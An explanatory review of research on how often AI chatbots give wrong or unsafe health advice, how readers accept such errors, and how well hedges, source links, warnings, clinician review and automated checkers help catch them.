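The widely reported figure that chatbots give problematic answers half the time comes from a study by Tiller and colleagues in *BMJ Open*. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises the study. In February 2025 the researchers put 50 questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek). They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic. They counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay reader who followed it without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment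 or to harm.

The questions covered cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, all subjects that attract misinformation. The researchers also worded them to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and acknowledge that this may have overstated the problem. Ordinary questions would probably produce a smaller share of bad answers than the 50% found here. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers.

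The release also says 58% of Grok's answers were highly problematic, but that figure seems to cover all of Grok's problematic answers. ScienceAlert presents it that way, alongside 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI.

A second alarming figure, a failure rate above 80%, comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (2026). Rao, Esmail and colleagues tested 21 models at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, on 29 cases from the professional edition of the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Six models came from OpenAI (from GPT-4o to GPT-5), six from Google (from Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.0 Pro) and five from Anthropic (from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 4.5 Opus). The others were DeepSeek V3 and R1, and Grok 3 and 4.

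Overall accuracy was between 81% and 90%. The failure rate often exceeded 80% only for differential diagnosis, which means listing the illnesses that could explain the symptoms. It counts any question that a model did not answer completely correctly, and the questions asked the models to select every correct option from a list. Such a score falls quickly as the list grows. If a model judges each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole question right only 20% of the time:

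0.85¹⁰ = 0.20

The models did best on the final diagnosis, after receiving the examination findings and test results. Patients at home rarely have those, so the weaker results for differential diagnosis may be more relevant to them. However, Rao and colleagues switched off web search and optional reasoning settings, which many people now use. They also used cases written for professionals, so their results do not measure how often answers to the public are wrong.

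Rates are lower for questions that patients might actually ask. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues put patients' requests for medical advice to four chatbots. The share of problematic answers ranged from 21.6% (Claude) to 43.2% (Llama), but only 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe.

Three further tests each covered one or two conditions. *Performance of large language models in delivering accurate and comprehensible patient information* covered heart failure and disease of the heart muscle. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* covered recurrent mouth ulcers, and *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* covered a wrist injury.

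| Subject | What the reviewers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heart conditions | Answers with significant errors or otherwise unsuitable | 2.2% to 13.4%, depending on the model |
| Mouth ulcers | Potentially unsafe answers | 16 of 150 (11%) |
| Wrist injury | Answers with an inaccurate or misleading statement | 8 of 44 (18%) |
| Wrist injury | Potentially harmful answers | 0 of 44 |

The wrist study included some of the newest models. All eight inaccurate answers came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and none from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity. None of the 44 answers was harmful, but with so small a sample the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 7%. Severity also depends on the subject, and a mistaken claim about a wrist ligament is unlikely to be fatal.

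One answer in the heart study shows how an error could pass through every step of the harm calculation. The question described a sudden weight gain of 5 kg and swelling in both legs, which can mean fluid retention from heart failure. The model listed kidney and liver problems and advised "drinking plenty of water", but patients with heart failure usually need to limit fluids. A lay reader would have little reason to question the advice because it sounds healthy, and it is easy to follow.

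### Missed emergencies

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, treating them as less urgent than they were, also rests on a narrow set of cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, counted 33 such errors in 64 responses, which covered only two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis. The researchers tested two versions of each illness 16 times each, changing details such as the patient's race and sex. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In all 33, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

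ChatGPT Health also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of cases that patients could have managed at home, although it sent none of them to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change, often towards less urgent care, when the patient said friends or family had played down the symptoms.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the 52% depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. The original test required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same cases, without the 16 variations, to six newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models under-triaged the emergencies in 17% of responses in the original format and 50% when they answered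 in their own words.

All of those free-text errors were recommendations to see a doctor the same day, which counted as too slow. Many free-text answers also included advice to go to hospital if a particular sign was present, which a four-point scale cannot record. Such an answer may be safe for a patient who checks for the sign and acts on it, but may not be safe for one who doesn't check. The replication therefore makes the 52% a less reliable estimate, but it doesn't show that the risk is small.

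Other tests found that chatbots recognised most emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but they chose the right level of urgency in fewer than half of all cases and tended to recommend too much care. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models were right in 89% of cases and confused routine appointments with home care more often than they missed emergencies.

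### What people say they do

Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about how they look for health information online. Of the 63 who had used chatbots for this, 30 had followed the advice and 12 had cross-checked it. With so few chatbot users, the true share who follow the advice could be from roughly 35% to 60%.

These figures are hard to use in estimating harm because the survey did not establish which answers were wrong, and people who followed the advice may have followed good advice. The four in five people who did not check a chatbot's answer did not necessarily accept it, since someone who has already decided to ignore an answer has no reason to check it. Respondents were less likely to follow advice from chatbots than advice from search engines, health websites, forums or social media, and also less likely to cross-check it.

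Experiments measure only what people say they would do, such as how willing Shekar and colleagues' participants were to follow low-accuracy answers. How often people detect errors is just as uncertain, with acceptance of wrong answers ranging from 23% in Denecke and Gabarron's survey to 87% in Shekar and colleagues' experiment. Using the higher figure in the calculation makes the estimated harm almost four times as large.

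Many people consult chatbots when the answer could change what they do. In a 2026 KFF poll cited in *CARE-Bench*, 41% of those who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### A patient who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known published case of harm. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide bought online and used it for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and began to hallucinate. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, and he recovered with treatment.

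The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true answer to a chemistry question and applied it to food. In that case, the problem was missing information about his purpose, and a careful reader could have checked the answer and found nothing false.

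A single case can show that a conversation with a chatbot can contribute to serious harm, and suggest how, but it can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. Doctors also publish cases because they are unusual. The same limits apply to success stories, such as a newspaper report, cited by Bean and colleagues, of a child whose chronic pain 17 doctors had failed to explain before ChatGPT suggested the cause.

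### Benefits, and what people would otherwise do

The harm calculation leaves out the benefits of chatbot answers. A chatbot can also persuade someone with a dangerous symptom to seek care, or reassure someone who would otherwise have spent a night in an emergency department. In the worked example, 3 answers in 10,000 led to harm. The chatbot would do more good than harm if 10 in 10,000 answers prevented harm of similar severity, but not if only 1 in 10,000 did. Researchers have no good estimate of how often chatbot answers prevent harm, either.

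Whether a chatbot helps depends on what people would do without it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people without a chatbot mostly searched the web, and they did as well as chatbot users or better. That comparison dates from 2024, and people who search the web now may read Google's AI summaries instead of the pages themselves. A chatbot that is right most of the time might be an improvement for someone who would otherwise have sought no help, but the experiment did not include a group without help.

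Weak evidence suggests that chatbots might lead people to take symptoms more seriously. Participants who used GPT-4o tended to choose more urgent care than the control group did, though Bean and colleagues did not consider the difference significant. Every group underestimated urgency, so a shift toward more urgent care would have been an improvement.

Human experts' answers can be less safe than chatbots'. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, a study of questions about weight-loss surgery, reviewers marked 17.3% of the experts' answers and 5.4% of the chatbots' as incorrect. They considered 9.8% of the experts' answers and about 2.7% of the chatbots' potentially harmful or misleading. Experts who answer questions for a study may take less care than they would with a patient, and they cannot examine anyone or ask about other symptoms. Still, it is hard to interpret a chatbot's error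 rate without knowing the error rate of the advice people would otherwise receive.

Breda and colleagues made a similar comparison for diagnosis. For 517 of the conversations, doctors read the transcript and listed the likely causes, and the chatbot's list was accurate more often than theirs. The doctors had to rely on the chatbot's questions, so the result does not show that the chatbot would do better than a doctor who could talk to the patient. The researchers also did not measure whether a better list of diagnoses led anyone to seek care sooner.

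Chatbots may also help people make better use of a doctor's appointment. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a chatbot designed to prepare people for an appointment with one given minimal instructions. Researchers offered the study to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. Participants who used the specialised chatbot more often said that they felt prepared and knew what to ask. They answered right after the conversation, before seeing a doctor, so the study doesn't show whether their care improved. Using a chatbot this way does give the doctor a chance to correct its mistakes before the patient acts on them.

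## What helps people catch the errors?

A remedy works if readers accept fewer wrong answers and still accept the right ones. In experiments, opening answers with a statement of uncertainty and linking to accurate sources have had some success by that test, but participants still accepted about half of the wrong answers or more. There is less evidence that warnings and reader training help, and both doctors and automated checks miss many errors.

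### Warnings that lower trust in everything

Chatbots commonly carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Denecke and Gabarron's survey could not show whether disclaimers help people notice errors. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a disclaimer with a much fuller warning. Some of the 500 participants saw only the disclaimer. The others first read a series of cards describing the risks of LLMs, either in general or for health, with or without an explanation of why LLMs produce them. Everyone then clicked through the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes and arthritis.

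The cards lowered trust in AI for health information by 0.45 standard deviations, and the health-specific cards lowered it more than the general ones. Overall, the cards did not make participants more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who did well on a two-question test of AI knowledge felt surer of their decisions after reading the cards, while those who did badly lost more trust without feeling any surer.

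Zhou and colleagues did not test participants on right and wrong answers, so the drop in trust may have been helpful or harmful. Take the reader from the earlier worked case, who accepts 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, and suppose that a warning raises this reader's threshold for acceptance by 0.45 standard deviations:

correct answers: z = 0.84 − 0.45 = 0.39, so the reader accepts 65%

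wrong answers: z = 0.25 − 0.45 = −0.20, so the reader accepts 42%

D-prime is still 0.59 with the warning. If 5 answers in 100 are wrong, the reader accepts 76 correct answers and 3 wrong ones without the warning, and 62 correct answers and 2 wrong ones with it. Using unrounded figures, the reader misses about 16 correct answers for each wrong one avoided. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than missing a correct one. A remedy that cut acceptance of wrong answers to 42% and left acceptance of correct ones at 80% would raise d-prime to 1.04.

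### Saying "I'm not sure, but"

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested a warning attached to individual answers. Their 404 participants each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and four of the eight were wrong.

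The study compared four groups. In one, half of the AI's answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right. A control group saw the same answers without hedges, and the fourth group had no AI.

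First-person doubt raised the share of questions participants got right from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal doubt raised it to 67.9%, which was not a significant improvement. The next table uses an exploratory analysis that separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. Participants count as accepting the AI's answer if their final answer matched it.

| Group and type of answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d-prime |
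|---|---|---|---|
| Control, no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 |
| No AI (same answer by chance or research) | 77.9% | 35.3% | 1.15 |

Within the first-person group, d-prime was almost the same for hedged and unhedged answers. A hedge made people a little more reluctant to accept that answer, whether it was right or wrong. The larger difference was between this group and the control group. People who saw some hedged answers were also better than the control group at judging unhedged ones. Perhaps they became more careful throughout, although they did not report significantly more internet searching. The groups had only about 100 people each, and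 the percentages come from separate statistical models, so some of this difference may be noise.

Participants without AI got more questions right (74.2%) than the control group, but that depends on how often the AI was wrong. Unhedged AI answers raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on questions the AI got right and lowered it by 31.7 points on questions it got wrong. At those rates, the AI helps people overall only if it is right more than 75% of the time:

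31.7 / (10.6 + 31.7) = 0.75

Current chatbots probably do better than that on ordinary health questions. But when a chatbot gets a question wrong, people may still be much worse off than if they had looked for the answer themselves.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the control group. A company that chose its wording by user preference might drop the hedges that reduced errors.

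More detailed displays of uncertainty have done worse. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, a third saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a fourth saw no uncertainty information.

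The shading came from the probabilities that the model gave to the pieces of each word as it wrote them:

uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log probability of the pieces)

If a word has two pieces, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its uncertainty is 1 − √(0.9 × 0.4) = 40%. This measures uncertainty about which word to write, not whether the statement is true. The score may be high for "often" because "usually" would fit as well, and low for a wrong dose.

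People who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no uncertainty information, but none of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Because half of the answers were wrong, a rise in agreement with no change in accuracy would mean that people's acceptance of right and wrong answers rose equally. The single score and the diagram did not raise agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram also led people to check less for themselves, such as by searching the web. Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that these participants relied on the uncertainty information shown with the AI's answers instead of looking for independent evidence. Ahmed and colleagues found that bolding the passages that contained errors had no significant effect on trust.

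### Links to sources

A link lets readers check an answer they don't know enough to judge, but it can also make the answer look well supported to readers who never open the link. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested which effect is stronger. They gave 308 people difficult questions, mostly on general knowledge, with AI answers that were right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages.

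| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative d-prime values mean that participants found wrong answers more convincing than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of people answered correctly in a pilot, so the changes in d-prime matter more than its level. Links led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, while explanations led them to accept more of both. Links helped less when an explanation came with them, as one usually does in a chatbot's answer.

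Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When people opened one, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, compared with about 76% when they didn't. They also accepted more of the right answers (82% against 75%). The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so this difference probably overstates the effect of clicking. Even if clicking caused all of it, people would still accept nearly two thirds of the wrong answers to these questions if everyone clicked.

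A self-contradictory explanation could also reveal an error. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, and then put Brazil's population at 213 million out of 430 million. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. Readers can notice a contradiction without expertise, but current models probably contradict themselves less often than 2024 models did.

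People open links about as rarely in other studies. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that users of several AI systems clicked on or hovered over references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the most engagement, with a click rate of about 12%. Satisfaction was high even with systems whose references were less accurate.

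Citations can do harm when readers don't open them. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random, and people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In another large experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), people spent more time on an answer that came with references but showed no sign of noticing when the references were invalid.

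The closest test with health advice is small. In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026), 57 people read a three-part chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health. One part contained a false statement, and each part had two links to accurate information. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, with a small bonus for each correct answer. Even so, 38 of the 57 opened no link. One explained, "The reason I use an AI chatbot is to get information in one place."

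The chatbot wrote in either a friendly or a scientific style. People reopened source pages more often with the friendly version, but four participants who loaded pages more than 20 times each may account for that difference. Style had no significant effect on how often people agreed with the chatbot or answered correctly. People could also answer correctly without catching the error. One participant read the chatbot's false claim that heart risks rise above 600 mg of caffeine, reasoned that 500 mg was close to that, and gave the right answer by accident.

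Requiring people to check would get round their reluctance. It did make people doubt Aida's false claims, though that experiment included no true ones.

### Training readers in advance

Another approach prepares people before they meet false information. Inoculation theory, which dates from the 1960s, holds that, as with a vaccine, someone who has practised refuting a weak version of a false argument should resist a stronger version later. Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried this with 65 people and a chatbot based on GPT-4o in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*.

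Each participant took four lessons on health topics. At the start of a lesson, participants rated how certain they were of a true claim on a 15-point scale. They then debated the claim with the chatbot, read about it, wrote a refutation of arguments against it or did nothing. After rating their certainty again, they read a persuasive five-paragraph text that attacked the claim with misused citations, and gave a final rating. Participants resisted the attack better after debating with the chatbot than after reading or writing, once the analysis accounted for their initial susceptibility. Szabó and colleagues describe the advantage over the older methods as nuanced.

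The experiment did not test whether people notice mistakes in AI answers. Participants discussed a claim and then immediately read false texts written to attack it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new prescription has had no such preparation and does not already know the right answer. No one could inoculate people against every wrong dose. A general habit, such as looking for the source of any number, might carry over across subjects, but testing this would require showing people unfamiliar answers, some right and some wrong.

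### A doctor in the loop

If lay readers cannot judge an answer, a clinician could check it first. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems already use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a doctor or another staff member edits the draft before sending it.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works with 20 primary care doctors. Each doctor reviewed 18 drafts, 4 of which contained errors. One misspelt a medicine name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

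The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average, and each error was missed by at least 13 of the 20. Only one doctor corrected all four. Each faulty draft was sent unedited by 35% to 45% of the doctors. Yet 90% of them said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

Unlike lay readers, these doctors had the training to recognise all four errors. Yet only 5 of the 20 caught the case of ketoacidosis, although its signs were typical, so lack of knowledge cannot be the only reason people miss errors. According to Medical Economics, the researchers suggested that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. In ordinary use, errors would probably be rarer than 4 in 18, which could reduce vigilance further.

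In other respects, patients are better placed than doctors to catch errors, because they have only one answer to read, know their own symptoms and have more at stake. A parent may know that a child has been drinking and urinating far more than usual, and a patient can compare a misspelt medicine name with the box. A doctor working through an inbox has less time for each message and is judging a draft that already looks finished.

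The simulation was small, and a full test would also count unnecessary changes to the 14 sound drafts.

Adding a doctor may also change how the patient reads the answer. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error and that patients miss 60% of the errors they receive. Without review, they would miss 12. If doctors catch a third of the errors, 13.3 still reach patients. Should patients become less careful because a doctor has approved the message, and miss 90% of those errors, the total is again 12:

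no review: 20 × 0.60 = 12

with review: 20 × 2/3 × 0.90 = 12

The rise from 60% to 90% is an assumption. In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, a "Doctor" label did not significantly raise trust in low-accuracy answers. But the example shows that when a review misses most errors, there is little room for patients to become less careful.

### Automated checks

Software can check an answer before anyone reads it. The simplest method is to give a second LLM the question and answer and ask it to look for errors. This costs little, but the second model may have been trained on much of the same text as the first and make the same mistakes. A related method is to ask the same question in several different wordings and flag answers that disagree. This can catch invented details that change each time, but not errors that the model repeats.

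In a retrieval check, software splits the answer into separate claims, searches trusted texts such as clinical guidelines or drug labels for each one, and compares the claim with what it finds. This should catch a starting dose of 500 mg of labetalol when the label gives 100 mg. The check will fail if the search returns the wrong passage, and it will miss an omitted warning unless the software separately looks up what a good answer should contain. It is hard to find measurements of how often retrieval checks miss errors or raise false alarms on patients' questions.

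Some figures are available on using a second model to check answers. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (Hussain, Malin and colleagues, 2026) studied answers from mental health chatbots. Panels that included clinicians, patients and caregivers had labelled 87 of 4,418 answers as containing a hallucination, and 124 of another set of 3,368 as leaving out something critical. For example, an answer to someone with thoughts of self-harm might suggest talking to a friend but not mention a crisis line.

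Leading LLMs used as judges were right only 52% of the time. SAC3, which looks for inconsistent answers, missed every hallucination and 84% of the omissions.

Hussain and colleagues did better by breaking the judgment into parts. An LLM scored each answer on 15 features, such as whether it contradicted itself or named something that might not exist, and a conventional classifier learned from the human labels how to weigh the scores. They report the result as F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that really contain an error) with recall (the share of errors that the checker flags):

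F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier's F1 score was 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions. If its precision and recall were equal, it missed 28% of the hallucinations, and 28% of its hallucination alarms were false. But other combinations of precision and recall could give the same F1. If it raised no false alarms, it missed 44% of the hallucinations and 53% of the omissions.

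People who did the same task scored 0.536 on average. That average covers only 55 of the 233 people who took part, because the researchers removed everyone who scored below 0.2. Some of those removed had seen no errors to find, while others had missed them. Among those who remained, members of the public averaged 0.667 and licensed mental health providers 0.426, but with only 15 members of the public and 9 providers, this is little evidence that lay readers are better judges.

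Because errors are rare, even a good checker raises many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a checker flags 80% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones:

wrong answers flagged: 20 × 0.80 = 16

right answers flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Three quarters of this checker's alarms are false, even though its d-prime of about 2.5 is well above that of any group of readers in the experiments described so far. The false alarms matter a lot if they cause 49 good answers to be withheld, but little if they only make the chatbot look up its sources again.

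An alarm could also determine which answers get a hedge. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted 48.0% of wrong answers with a first-person hedge and 56.4% of those without one. At those rates, if 80% of wrong answers carried a hedge, people would accept about 50% of all wrong answers. The effect might be larger in practice, since people could learn to take hedges seriously if most hedges were justified.

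### What readers, designers and health services can do

Readers cannot check everything, so they should focus on statements that would change what they do, such as a dose or advice to stay at home. Opening the source and finding the sentence that supports the claim is better than trusting the link. A separate search may be better still. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants without AI correctly answered 65% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 33% in the control group, and took about half a minute less per question. Someone with symptoms that could be an emergency should call for help before checking anything.

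Product designers can use first-person hedges, ideally on answers that an automated check has flagged, but should be wary of shading uncertain words. People dislike leaving the conversation, so a chatbot could show the supporting passage beside the claim, though this still needs testing. User satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a design helps, because people liked the hedged system less even though it helped them most.

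Health services that use AI drafts should measure how many errors their doctors catch and how many unnecessary corrections they make. They can do this by planting known errors in practice drafts that never reach a patient. It may help if doctors read the patient's message and decide how urgent it is before they see the draft, so that a plausible reply about a stomach bug doesn't shape their first impression. Messages that mention possible danger signs could go to a doctor without any draft. All of these steps take time, so a service that introduces AI drafts mainly to save time will save less of it.
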